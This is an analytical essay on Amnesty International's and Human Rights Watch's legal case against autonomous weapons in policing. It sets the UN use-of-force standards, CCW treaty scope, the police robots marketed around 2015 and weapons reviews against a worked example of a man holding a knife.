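# Amnesty International's legal case against autonomous weapons in policing and law enforcement

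## The law on police force and Amnesty's first objections, 2013–2014

Amnesty International argues that police and border forces could not lawfully use weapons that select and attack people without human control, and that any treaty on such weapons must cover law enforcement as well as war. It has made this argument in papers and in submissions to the United Nations, not in a lawsuit.

### Two bodies of law

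Humanitarian law is the international law on how parties may fight an armed conflict. Human rights law covers what states owe to individuals, in peace and in war, and it governs policing. Under humanitarian law, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter asleep in a trench, even though he poses no immediate threat, as long as he has not surrendered or been disabled by wounds. Under human rights law, a police officer who finds a wanted gang member asleep may not shoot him for being a gang member. She may shoot only if the danger he poses justifies it and milder means would not work.

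Human rights law still applies in war, but the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law then determines which killings count as arbitrary. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that "proportionality" also has a different meaning in each body of law. In war it means weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, while in policing it limits how much force an officer may use against a given threat. A machine that could satisfy the rules of war would therefore not necessarily satisfy the rules for police.

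Amnesty relies on three texts of unequal legal weight. The strongest is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, which provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." It binds every state that has joined the Covenant, and Article 4 forbids states to suspend it even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But Article 6 does not define "arbitrarily", which leaves unclear when a police officer may fire. Some of the drafters proposed a list of permissible killings, but according to Human Rights Watch, the group decided against one to keep the emphasis on the prohibition.

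Two later UN texts give more detail. The General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979, and a UN crime prevention congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. Article 3 of the Code permits force "only when strictly necessary" and only as far as duty requires. Principle 9 of the Basic Principles limits the use of firearms, broadly, to cases of grave danger to life or limb. Neither text is a treaty that states can ratify, so a government that ignores them can argue that it never agreed to be bound.

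Amnesty answered that reply in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), its main paper on the subject. It argued that the core provisions on force only spell out duties that states already have under treaties or customary international law (the law that grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it). It noted that a very large number of states took part in developing the Principles. It also cited a UN special rapporteur and the legal scholar Nigel Rodley to support the view that at least Article 3 of the Code and Principle 9 reflect binding law.

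That much is hard to dispute. If the Covenant forbids arbitrary killing, some test has to define "arbitrary", and states themselves developed this one. But the argument does not cover every provision of both documents. Amnesty also invokes the provisions on negotiation, training and medical aid, which are not on its short list of rules that are certainly binding. A government could accept Principle 9 as law and treat the rest as good practice.

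Article 6 protects life, so for weapons that injure without killing, Amnesty International turned to Article 9 of the Covenant, on security of person. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 9 as forbidding officials to inflict bodily injury without justification. In the worst cases the ban on torture also applies, and it binds all states whatever treaties they have joined.

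### What counts as autonomous

With a remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, a distant operator picks the target and fires. A semi-autonomous weapon performs some tasks itself, such as patrolling a route or detecting an intruder, but leaves the targeting and firing decisions to a person. An autonomous weapons system (AWS) makes those decisions itself. Christof Heyns (2013), in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, used a definition that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed, under which an AWS, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Heyns warned against reading free will or moral agency into the word "autonomous". Unlike automatic machines, such as household appliances, autonomous ones work in open and changing surroundings, which makes their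 actions harder to predict.

Specialists often describe the same distinctions in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person's decision, "on the loop" if the person watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" otherwise. Heyns would count supervisors as out of the loop in practice when the machine they watch may decide in nanoseconds, on information they cannot see. Some hardware can also fit more than one category. Samsung Techwin's guard robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea detected people by infrared and had human operators, but they also had an "automatic mode".

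In 2015, Amnesty defined an "autonomous" weapon as one that can select targets and trigger an attack without meaningful human control "that can ensure the lawful use of force". Unlike Heyns's wording, which describes what the machine does, this definition includes a legal standard, so a weapon no longer counts as autonomous once people control it well enough to keep its use lawful. This comes close to settling the dispute by definition, but Amnesty still has to rule out by argument the possibility that a machine could, in principle, keep within the law without human help.

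The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent unnecessary harm from weapons. Roughly, it means that people understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough, and have enough influence over its use of force, to keep that use lawful. Amnesty International acknowledged in 2015 that the term had no agreed or legal definition. There was no agreement then on how much understanding is enough or how close to the moment of firing a person must decide.

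### How the argument began

Organised opposition to autonomous weapons began as a campaign about war. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013, calling for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign objected that robots would lack the judgement the laws of war require and that it would be unclear who was responsible for what they did. It also feared an arms race, and that countries would be more willing to fight if fewer soldiers were likely to die. The statement was about "life or death decisions on the battlefield" and did not mention policing.

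The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots describes Amnesty as a co-founder, which is loosely true. Amnesty was not among the seven organisations that met in New York or the nine on the first steering committee, but it joined early. By July 2013 it had issued its first "action alert" on the subject, as Wareham (2013) noted in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the campaign's account of its first months.

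Heyns's report prompted that alert. A special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council, and Heyns's mandate was unlawful killing, in or out of war. He presented the report to the Council on 30 May 2013. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose such a framework within a year.

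Heyns gave only four short paragraphs to the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, but they contain an early version of Amnesty's later case. He observed that drone use had spread easily from recognised battlefields to other places, and that governments had used drones against suspected terrorists in countries where there might be no war. He said a state could also use autonomous weapons at home, against demonstrators or in a "war" on drugs, and that robots do not question their commanders. He thought the risk of arbitrary killing was particularly high in domestic law enforcement because human rights law sets stricter requirements there. He did not work through the police standards to show which ones a machine would fail to meet.

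Heyns was also more guarded than the campaigners. He granted that robots would not act out of panic, revenge or prejudice, and that they could leave a digital trail for investigators. A robot might also hold its fire where a soldier, unsure whether a stranger was a civilian, would shoot to stay alive. This last point applies well to policing, because officers may fire in self-defence. A machine has no life to defend, so a state could hold it to a tighter rule. Heyns concluded that autonomous weapons could foreseeably comply with both bodies of law in some circumstances, and that anyone wishing to deploy them would have to prove this for each use.

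Two dozen states responded in the Council, and Wareham described it as the first debate on the subject in any multilateral forum. Pakistan supported a ban, Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium, and only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban. Russia's delegate asked about non-combat uses, and Sierra Leone's asked whether sending such robots after untried terrorist suspects, away from any conflict, might amount to extrajudicial execution. But Brazil and France suggested moving the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty about weapons of war that does not apply to riots and similar disturbances.

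Discussion of autonomous weapons moved to the CCW on 15 November 2013, when its member states accepted a French proposal for four days of informal expert talks in Geneva in May 2014. The mandate referred to "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Both the forum and this label directed attention to armies rather than police forces with tear gas.

Human Rights Watch tried to widen the agenda on the eve of the meeting by publishing *Shaking the Foundations*, a 26-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, on 12 May 2014. In its press release, *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing*, it described the report as the first detailed assessment of the risks in law enforcement. The report's three arguments depend to different degrees on the state of technology.

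The argument from the right to life depends heavily on how well a machine can judge people. Police may kill only when force is necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Human Rights Watch held that each condition requires reading people in ways that programmers could not specify in advance. A robot might see a weapon but misread a tone of voice, and a person unsure how to behave in front of a machine might look threatening by mistake. Human Rights Watch relied on roboticists' opinions about the foreseeable future, with no test of any actual system.

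Human Rights Watch added that robots would lack the human reluctance to kill, and cited S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Historians have long disputed that figure, and it concerns soldiers, not police. Human Rights Watch conceded that the law does not require compassion, but argued that compassion helps officers obey the law.

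Better sensors would do less to answer the other two arguments. The right to a remedy requires that someone be held accountable for an unlawful killing, and Human Rights Watch expected that no one would be. A court cannot punish a machine, a commander might be unable to foresee what it would do, and victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer. The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss, so letting it decide to kill is wrong however accurately it chooses its targets. This argument is the hardest of the three to turn into a legal rule, because the Covenant does not specify who or what must make the decision.

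### Amnesty's statements of May 2014

Amnesty addressed the CCW meeting when it opened on 13 May. Amnesty International (2014) welcomed the talks but asked whether the CCW could deal with law enforcement at all. Participants including Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa raised human rights law that week, but Human Rights Watch (2014) told the delegates on 15 May that the debate had so far centred on armed conflict.

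Two weeks later, Amnesty took the argument back to the Human Rights Council in a written statement dated 30 May 2014. Its main request was a prohibition on the development, transfer, deployment and use of AWS. Amnesty said governments that did not accept the need for a ban should at least adopt Heyns's moratorium and extend it to less-lethal robots. It also urged each state to draw up a national policy that took account of human rights law.

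Amnesty included less-lethal weapons partly because a measure confined to "lethal" systems would have missed the robots that companies were designing for police. Companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, Jordan, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere were already advertising police robots that fired tear gas, rubber or plastic bullets and electric-shock darts, though these robots were not yet fully autonomous. Such munitions can kill, and governments could use them to break up peaceful assemblies. Amnesty therefore preferred the term AWS, without the word "lethal".

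Amnesty's demand was still narrower than its reasoning. It asked for the moratorium to cover only less-lethal weapons whose foreseeable injuries "could easily be fatal". But Article 3 of the Code governs force of any kind, so if a machine cannot judge necessity, it cannot lawfully use even force that causes only pain.

Amnesty extended its case beyond war partly because it predicted that military AWS would be used outside armed conflict, as other weapons had been, and partly because of what it thought policing requires. It accepted that robots might outperform people in some technical respects. But it argued that using force lawfully in fast-changing situations takes human judgement and empathy, exercised by trained officers who can be held accountable, and that a robot could not by itself tell a legal order from an illegal one. It called compliance with the standards "inconceivable" without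 meaningful human control. Heyns had found compliance foreseeable in some circumstances, and at this stage Amnesty offered little to resolve the disagreement beyond quoting the standards and asserting that machines could not meet them.

Amnesty wanted a higher standard of proof than Heyns, who had asked for "considerable proof". It wanted states to show "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, that each specific use of each type of weapon could be fully lawful. The 2015 paper kept the burden on states but dropped the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

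Amnesty had just questioned the CCW's reach, but its last request was for states to replace the convention's informal talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, with a view to negotiations. In November 2014, states agreed instead to hold a second informal meeting, lasting five days, in April 2015.

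## The 2015 paper: could a machine obey the rules on police force?

Amnesty International launched *Autonomous Weapons Systems* in Geneva in April 2015, during the second round of CCW talks. It raised five issues: that the CCW does not cover policing, that autonomous weapons could not comply with human rights law and policing standards, that semi-autonomous weapons are already hard to reconcile with that law, that states need independent weapons reviews if they will not agree to a ban, and that autonomous weapons would erode accountability. The argument about policing standards matters most because if a machine could follow the rules on police force, the case for a ban would rest on ethics and accountability alone.

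### The rules applied to a man with a knife

Suppose a man is standing in a busy street, holding a kitchen knife. The police send a robot that carries a loudspeaker, an electric-shock weapon and a gun, and no officer decides when it uses them.

Principle 4 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) applies from the moment the robot arrives. Police must try non-violent means as far as possible, and may use force only if other means are ineffective or have no prospect of working. So the robot would first have to work out what is happening. The man may be threatening someone, but he may also be suicidal, a cook on his break, or someone holding off an attacker the camera cannot see. If he is dangerous, the robot would have to talk to him and judge from his answers, or his silence, whether talking is working. He may be deaf or not speak the language. Clearing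 the street and waiting for a negotiator might be enough.

Amnesty International holds that if none of that works, police must choose the least harmful means likely to succeed. It bases this duty on Principle 4, though Principle 5, which tells officers to "minimize damage and injury", is a better source for it. The robot would have to predict whether shock darts would get through the man's coat, and whether he would fall into the traffic.

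Now the man starts walking towards some onlookers, and Principle 9 applies. It allows police to use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life, to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. Police may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

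The robot would therefore have to judge whether he is attacking, wandering or coming to surrender, how soon he could reach anyone, and who is standing behind him. If he drops the knife, the justification for shooting may disappear within a second. If he runs, the robot would have to judge whether he still endangers others, because the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) rules out potentially lethal force against a fleeing suspect who poses no serious and imminent threat. If he is hurt, Principle 5 requires medical aid as early as possible.

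Principle 20 tells governments to train officers in police ethics, the peaceful settlement of conflicts, crowd behaviour, persuasion, negotiation and mediation. These skills might get a man with a knife to put it down, and Amnesty International called them "inherently human skills which cannot be automated or roboticized". But Principle 20 is about training and sets no test for a particular use of force. A robot that negotiated badly would cause a breach of Principle 4 if better negotiation could have ended the confrontation peacefully.

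Giving the robot an electric-shock weapon instead of a gun would not solve the problem. Principle 9 would no longer apply directly, because a shock weapon is not a firearm, but Principle 4 covers all force. The UN Human Rights Committee allows less-lethal weapons only where milder measures have failed or would clearly fail, and wants states to avoid them in crowd control where less harmful means would do. Heyns warned the General Assembly that police might rely on the label "less lethal" and stop asking whether the force was excessive, Common Dreams (2014) reported. Governments can reply that Principle 2 encourages them to develop non-lethal weapons so that police shoot fewer people. That is a good argument for replacing the robot's gun with a shock weapon, but not for letting the robot decide when to fire.

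### Do machines lack the skill?

Amnesty treated two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that machines lack the skill to make these judgements. The second is that the law requires a human to make them, however skilled machines become.

For the claim about skill, Amnesty International relied partly on Heyns, who had written that robots are good with quantities but poor at the qualitative assessments that human life calls for. It also quoted an open letter of October 2013, in which computing experts from 37 countries questioned whether robot weapons could meet the legal requirements. They cited the lack of clear scientific evidence that such weapons could identify targets accurately and judge proportionate force, either then or in the foreseeable future. This was a reasonable position in 2013, but new evidence could change it. Amnesty's confidence varied within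 the paper, from "very unlikely" and "improbable" to "not possible". When it argued that police work would be hard to reduce to algorithms, it seems to have had in mind rules that programmers write in advance, but much of the AI built since then learns from examples.

Amnesty's claim no longer holds for persuasion, which was on its list of things that nobody could automate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

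However, de-escalating a confrontation with an armed person differs from persuading someone in conversation. Someone deciding whether to give to charity is usually calm and has time to listen. The man with the knife may be drunk, psychotic, or frightened of the machine. Whoever talks to him has to watch his hands and the people around him while speaking, and a mistake could kill someone. So the result refutes the general claim that persuasion is inherently human, but leaves open whether a robot could talk this man down.

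Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) is somewhat more careful about the state of technology. It acknowledges that companies already sell video systems that they say can spot weapons, but repeats the 2014 objection that a machine may misread the person holding one. It also sees little prospect "at present" of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person could. The report then calls it unlikely that a machine could ever read people as well as people do, but it has much less evidence for that prediction than for its claims about machines in 2025.

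Even a very accurate machine would have trouble with crowds, because dangerous people are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a crowd of 10,000 includes 10 dangerous people, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 10 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven people flagged would have done nothing to justify force.

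A human officer with the same error rates would do no better without further checks. Officers can walk over, ask a question and see what happens, but a machine could also check again, for example with a second detector. If that detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, only about one harmless person would stay on the list. But similar detectors often make the same mistakes, so both may mistake the same umbrella for a rifle. The arithmetic is a reason never to use force based on a single detection, whether by a person or a machine. This matters legally because police have to justify force against each particular person, so a low error rate across a crowd doesn't justify shooting one harmless member of it. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to "individuate" force.

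### Does the law require a human to decide?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Amnesty International explicitly made the legal claim that the decision to use force "can only be made by a human being". It cited the references to ethics in the Basic Principles and the duties in the Code of Conduct to serve the community and protect human dignity.

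No clause of the United Nations text says this. The references to ethics in Principles 1 and 20 concern how governments write rules and train officers, which people could still do if machines did the shooting. Other clauses help Amnesty more. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and, in most cases, give a warning before they fire. Principle 18 requires them to have suitable "moral, psychological and physical qualities", and Principle 21 provides for stress counselling. The drafters clearly had human officers in mind, but in 1990 they had no reason to consider anything else, and a text that assumes human officers does not necessarily forbid machines.

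A government could argue that the robot is only a weapon and that the "official" is the person who deployed it, but this argument may not cover every deployment. Principle 9 forbids officials to use firearms against people except in the listed circumstances. An officer who sees the man with the knife threaten someone and then sends the robot towards him could claim to have judged that threat, but an officer who sets the robot to patrol a district for a month could not have judged threats that had yet to arise. To defend the patrol, the government would have to say that Principle 9 is satisfied whenever the threat turns out to be real, even if no official assessed it. That would be an odd reading of a text that focuses so heavily on officers' conduct, though the wording does not rule it out.

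Principles 25 and 26 also support Amnesty. They protect officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force, and deny the excuse of superior orders to officers who knew that an order was manifestly unlawful and could have refused it. Refusal by individual officers is thus one of the system's safeguards. This gives legal weight to Amnesty's 2014 objection that a robot could not by itself tell a legal order from an illegal one. A manufacturer might build in some limits, but a government that wanted to abuse the machine could have them removed. This objection would remain even if the machine could assess threats very well.

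The UN Human Rights Committee has given the legal claim partial support. Paragraph 14 of its general comment restricts less-lethal weapons to appropriately trained officials, which again implies a human user. In paragraph 65, the committee says that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. That puts the burden of proof on governments, as Amnesty wants, but it also implies that a government might in principle meet it.

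The Committee went further on protests. In its General Comment 37 of 2020, which Human Rights Watch quotes, it wrote that weapons able to use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, had already said that officers at assemblies should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". These are the clearest statements of a human-control rule in policing. Neither binds states as a treaty does. The Committee's rule also covers only lethal force, so it excludes much of what police fire at crowds.

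In 2015 Amnesty said little about protests beyond warning that governments could use the weapons to suppress them. Human Rights Watch supplied most of the detail ten years later. Police must avoid force, or keep it to a minimum, when they disperse a gathering that is unlawful but peaceful, and even at a violent one they may shoot only on the grounds in Principle 9. (Human Rights Watch misquotes that principle as covering people who are dangerous "or" resist arrest. The original says "and", so resistance alone does not justify shooting.) A machine would need to distinguish peaceful gatherings from violent ones. Pushing and shoving do not make a protest violent, marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, and peaceful people may be fighting off counter-demonstrators.

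Human Rights Watch also feared that people would stay at home if they knew they might face such machines. The machines could have this chilling effect without firing, and better accuracy might not remove it. But armed officers and surveillance drones frighten protesters too, and Human Rights Watch did not show that autonomy would make the effect larger.

### A machine with no life to defend

The hardest objection for Amnesty comes from a point Heyns made in 2013, that a robot need not fear for its life. An officer may shoot the man with the knife because he is three metres away and she expects to die. A robot could let him reach it, and only equipment would be lost. If nobody else were nearby, Principle 9 would give the robot no grounds to shoot, and the man would be safer than he would be facing a frightened officer.

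Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act from fear or anger, but repeats its 2014 point that they would also lack the human reluctance to kill. Programmers could restrain a robot in another way, by forbidding it to shoot in its own defence. In an empty street, such a rule might work better than an officer's reluctance.

The advantage shrinks once other people are in danger. If the man is running at a child, the child may die if the robot holds fire, so the robot must again judge whether the threat is imminent and whether anything less than shooting him would stop him.

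A better reply is that remote control offers the same benefit. An officer who operates the robot from a van down the road is also out of the knife's reach and can wait just as long. Restraint is possible because she is out of danger, and she can stay out of danger while still making the decision herself. Heyns (2016) reached a conclusion consistent with this reply in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, published in *Human Rights Quarterly*. He accepted that autonomous functions can enhance human autonomy where people keep meaningful control, and argued that the law should then hold those people to higher standards of responsibility. He concluded that without such control the weapons should have no role in law enforcement, because police, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, and human rights standards require more personal involvement in decisions about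 force. His view in 2013 was less firm, as he then thought that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances.

Radio links fail, and a remote operator may be too slow to stop a sudden attack. A government could try to defend autonomy for those cases, but they are a narrow exception in which the robot would have to fire quickly instead of holding back.

### Amnesty's dilemma of 2024

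In 2024 Amnesty International added an argument that would also apply to very capable machines. The law requires officers to keep reassessing the situation so as to avoid or minimise force, and a machine programmed in advance for certain situations cannot do this. A machine that adapts to subtle cues in real time is "inherently unpredictable", and so outside meaningful human control. Amnesty concluded that police could not lawfully use either kind of machine.

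Neither half of this argument is as strong as it sounds. A machine with fixed instructions can still reassess constantly, as a thermostat does. It could check the man's distance from the nearest bystander many times a second and lower its weapon as soon as he stepped back. But it cannot respond sensibly to something its designers never thought of, such as a man holding out the knife handle first to surrender it. A machine can also adapt to what it sees without rewriting itself. Engineers can train a system, stop it learning, and test that fixed version on thousands of staged encounters to estimate how often it goes wrong, though they could not foresee every mistake. A system that keeps learning on the street is much harder to vouch for, because police are no longer using the version they tested.

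Human officers are adaptable and unpredictable too, and the law does not ban them for it. Amnesty can answer that an officer is responsible for her own decisions, whereas a machine needs someone else to control it. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the claim that a human must decide, so the dilemma cannot independently prove that claim. It does show that the more varied the situations a machine can handle, the harder it is to establish beforehand that it will handle them lawfully.

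Amnesty International connected unpredictability with the law by citing paragraph 12 of General Comment 36, in which the UN Human Rights Committee lists "lack of predictability" among the elements of arbitrariness. Amnesty observed that predictability is also a key notion in the debate on autonomous weapons, but the word has a different meaning in that debate. The Committee took the phrase from its earlier decisions, and its footnote cites *Hugo van Alphen v. The Netherlands* (1990), in which the authorities held a Dutch solicitor for nine weeks during a tax fraud investigation, largely because he would not break professional secrecy. The question was whether a detention that followed the rules of criminal procedure could still be arbitrary. Predictability in that setting concerns how the state uses its legal powers, not how a device behaves.

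The drafting history also supports this. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), members argued about self-defence by private individuals when they discussed the draft paragraph on arbitrariness. They discussed new weapons under a separate paragraph, where the rapporteur mentioned the robot used the week before to kill a gunman in Dallas with a bomb.

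Amnesty could still argue by analogy that if people cannot tell what behaviour will cause a police machine to shoot them, the state is also using its power over them unpredictably in the Committee's sense. But that would extend paragraph 12 to a new problem, and paragraph 65 offers stronger support because it is about autonomous weapons.

### Dignity and trust

The argument from dignity does not depend on how well machines perform. In 2015 Amnesty International treated it as an ethical concern with some legal basis, citing the preambles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Covenant, along with Article 10 of the Covenant. That basis is narrow because Article 10 protects people in detention, and a person on the street has not been detained. Amnesty's 2024 submission added a more relevant text, Article 2 of the Code of Conduct. Article 2 requires officers to respect and protect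 human dignity, but does not specify what this requires of the process that leads to a shot.

Human Rights Watch gave the fullest answer to that question. It repeated its 2014 argument that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, and also objected that developers reduce future targets to data before anyone knows who they will be. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter in Leiden University's repository, accepts that autonomous weapons might be able to follow the rules of combat, but argues that leaving people out of decisions involving conflicting values would violate human dignity.

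But human officers do not always consider a victim's worth either. An officer may shoot out of panic or contempt, and courts judge the shot mainly by the threat and the alternatives. Human Rights Watch can reply that a person, unlike a machine, is at least capable of that respect. Still, the man with the knife might reasonably prefer to face whichever was less likely to kill him, the officer or the machine. The dignity argument gives states a serious reason to write a new rule, but it is weaker support for the claim that existing law already contains one.

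Amnesty International also predicted that police would send these machines into poor, high-crime neighbourhoods where people already had bad experiences of the police. It argued that encounters would escalate because residents would react differently to a robot and could not negotiate with it or signal surrender. In 2024 it added that such weapons would weaken the community consent on which lawful policing depends. The point about surrender is legal, because a killing is arbitrary if the machine shoots someone after failing to recognise that he has given up. Lost trust is a good reason for a police force not to buy the machine, but it does not by itself make a particular use of force unlawful.

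Amnesty offered no evidence of how residents would react, and some people whom officers have mistreated might prefer a machine. A lot would depend on whose faces and movements it misread. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. None was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men, but one was wrong about over 20 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the other two about over 34 per cent. Guessing gender is a different task from judging a threat, and newer systems may do better. But a weapon with a similar imbalance would most often misjudge people who in many places already have the most reason to distrust the police.

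## The 2015 paper: treaty scope, existing robots, weapons reviews and responsibility

The rest of the 2015 paper is mostly about which treaty could bind police forces, who would check a weapon before police bought it, and who would answer for a wrongful shooting. It also describes robots that companies were already marketing.

### A treaty that excludes riots

The CCW's protocols each ban or restrict a type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. At first they applied mainly to wars between states. In December 2001 a review conference in Geneva extended all the existing protocols to armed conflicts within a single state, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Reported at Second CCW Review Conference* (2002) recorded. But the amended Article 1(2) excludes "internal disturbances and tensions", including riots and isolated acts of violence, because they are not armed conflicts.

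If states added a protocol with this scope that banned the use of AWS, an army fighting rebels could not send a gun-carrying robot against them. If the war then subsided into rioting, the police could use the same robot on the rioters without breaching the protocol, though human rights law would still apply. Some armies might have even more freedom, because the amendment binds only states that accept it. Israel and Pakistan both belong to the CCW, but neither is among the 89 states listed on the page *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

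Paragraph 7 of Article 1 allows later protocols to set their own scope, although Amnesty International treated the exclusion of policing as settled. Verdragenbank records that when Mexico accepted the amendment in 2003, it declared that paragraph 7 left future protocols free to cover the situations that paragraph 2 excludes. CCW states could therefore write a protocol on AWS that also bound the police. The obstacle is political, since they decide by consensus and a single government could keep riots outside the protocol's scope. A ban on production and transfer might also stop police forces from getting the weapons, though a government could claim that it was making them for police use only.

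Many states at the 2014 talks had treated AWS only as military weapons. Amnesty International replied that soldiers often do police work, that weapons of war end up with police and even criminals, and that human rights law still applies in wartime. It quoted Heyns's observation that armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that they often abandon such intentions once a technology offers an advantage over an enemy.

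The April 2015 meeting paid more attention to human rights. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) describes a session at which Heyns urged states to consider uses outside armed conflict. Ireland said the subject went beyond humanitarian law and needed discussion in human rights forums. But when the Chilean chair summed up the session, she asked whether states wanted to give machines "the power to kill in war".

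### Robots on the market in 2015

Amnesty International listed seven systems, drawing partly on brochures that companies handed out at arms fairs in 2009 and 2013. It called them semi-autonomous and said that people directly controlled their targeting and firing. Eight months later, *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015) described several of the same machines in more detail. Crowley wrote it for Bradford University's Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project and the Omega Research Foundation, which investigates the trade in police and military equipment. The table combines the two accounts for four of the seven systems.

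| System and country | What it could fire or release | What it did by itself | Who controlled firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHawk drone, United States | Grenades, shotgun rounds or electric-shock projectiles | Took off, landed and followed a programmed route | A human operator |
| RiotBot ground robot, Spain | Pepper balls, up to 900 a minute | Nothing of note; the operator also steered and aimed | An operator who could be over 1.5 km away |
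| Guardium border vehicle, Israel | Lethal and less-lethal weapons of unspecified types | Patrolled, avoided obstacles and reacted to unplanned events under preset guidelines | A remote operator |
| AB2K irritant dispenser, United States | Thick smoke mixed with tear gas or pepper | Nothing of note | An operator up to four miles away |

The label "semi-autonomous" overstates the autonomy of RiotBot and the AB2K, which were remote-controlled. Amnesty singled out the ShadowHawk as having "fully autonomous functions", but the specification it relied on concerned the avionics, the electronics that fly and land the aircraft, rather than a system for deciding whom to shock.

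The ShadowHawk is better evidence for Amnesty's warning that military equipment reaches police. The sheriff's office in Montgomery County, Texas, bought one in 2011 with a federal homeland security grant, initially for surveillance. Crowley noted that within a year the chief deputy told a newspaper the office was considering rubber bullets and tear gas for the drone.

Amnesty International said it was "only a matter of time" before such systems became fully autonomous, but crude autonomous versions already existed. Crowley found that a Chinese state-owned factory was marketing tear-gas mines for riot control that went off when lifted or knocked over. A German company, SIDAG, had developed a system that detected an intruder, sounded a warning and then released tear gas in automatic doses until guards arrived. *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*, Amnesty's press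 release for the paper, also mentions police robots that "fire automatically when touched", but none of the seven entries in its table describes one.

Heyns would probably have called these devices automatic rather than autonomous, but the legal objection applies to them at least as strongly. A tear-gas mine cannot distinguish a rioter from a paramedic, and no officer decides at the time whether a particular person should be gassed. Amnesty focused on machines becoming more sophisticated and paid less attention to the cheaper option of connecting a simple sensor to a weapon, which has the same result.

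There was little evidence for robots that assess people before attacking them. Amnesty gave no date for its prediction, so delay could not refute it. Several of the products were also further from police use than their brochures suggested. Metal Storm, which made another of the seven systems, the 30-barrel launcher FireStorm FURY, had gone into voluntary administration in 2012. Crowley found no documented widespread police use of remote-controlled tear-gas weapons, and one American maker of an armed robot told him it had not sold any to police or armed forces. A human operated the robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016.

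Amnesty's third issue, however, did not depend on the prediction. Amnesty also said that existing weapons already raised doubts about whether their operators had enough control, but it gave little detail. Crowley provided some. A South Korean company told him that its vehicle-mounted launcher, the Stark, "can't aim any target precisely" and was for dispersing crowds at up to 180 metres. The company argued that officers who feel safe inside a vehicle are less likely to fire improperly in self-defence, which resembles the argument that robots would show restraint. That may be true, but even a calm officer cannot match force to each person's conduct without being able to aim. An American company advertised a launcher called IronFist that could fire more than 250 small tear-gas grenades into a crowd within two minutes. Both weapons have a human operator, but neither gives the operator much control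 over who gets hurt.

### Who checks a police weapon?

Several governments thought existing law already contained a safeguard in the legal review of new weapons. Wareham reported that Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to such reviews at the April 2015 meeting. The duty to conduct them comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the Protocol or any other international law that binds it would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

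Amnesty International objected that Article 36 does not explain how to conduct a review. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, only a few countries were known to have formal procedures. Amnesty added that those countries followed differing standards and often kept the results secret. India also noted at the meeting that software can change a weapon gradually, so it is unclear when an upgraded weapon becomes a new one that needs a review.

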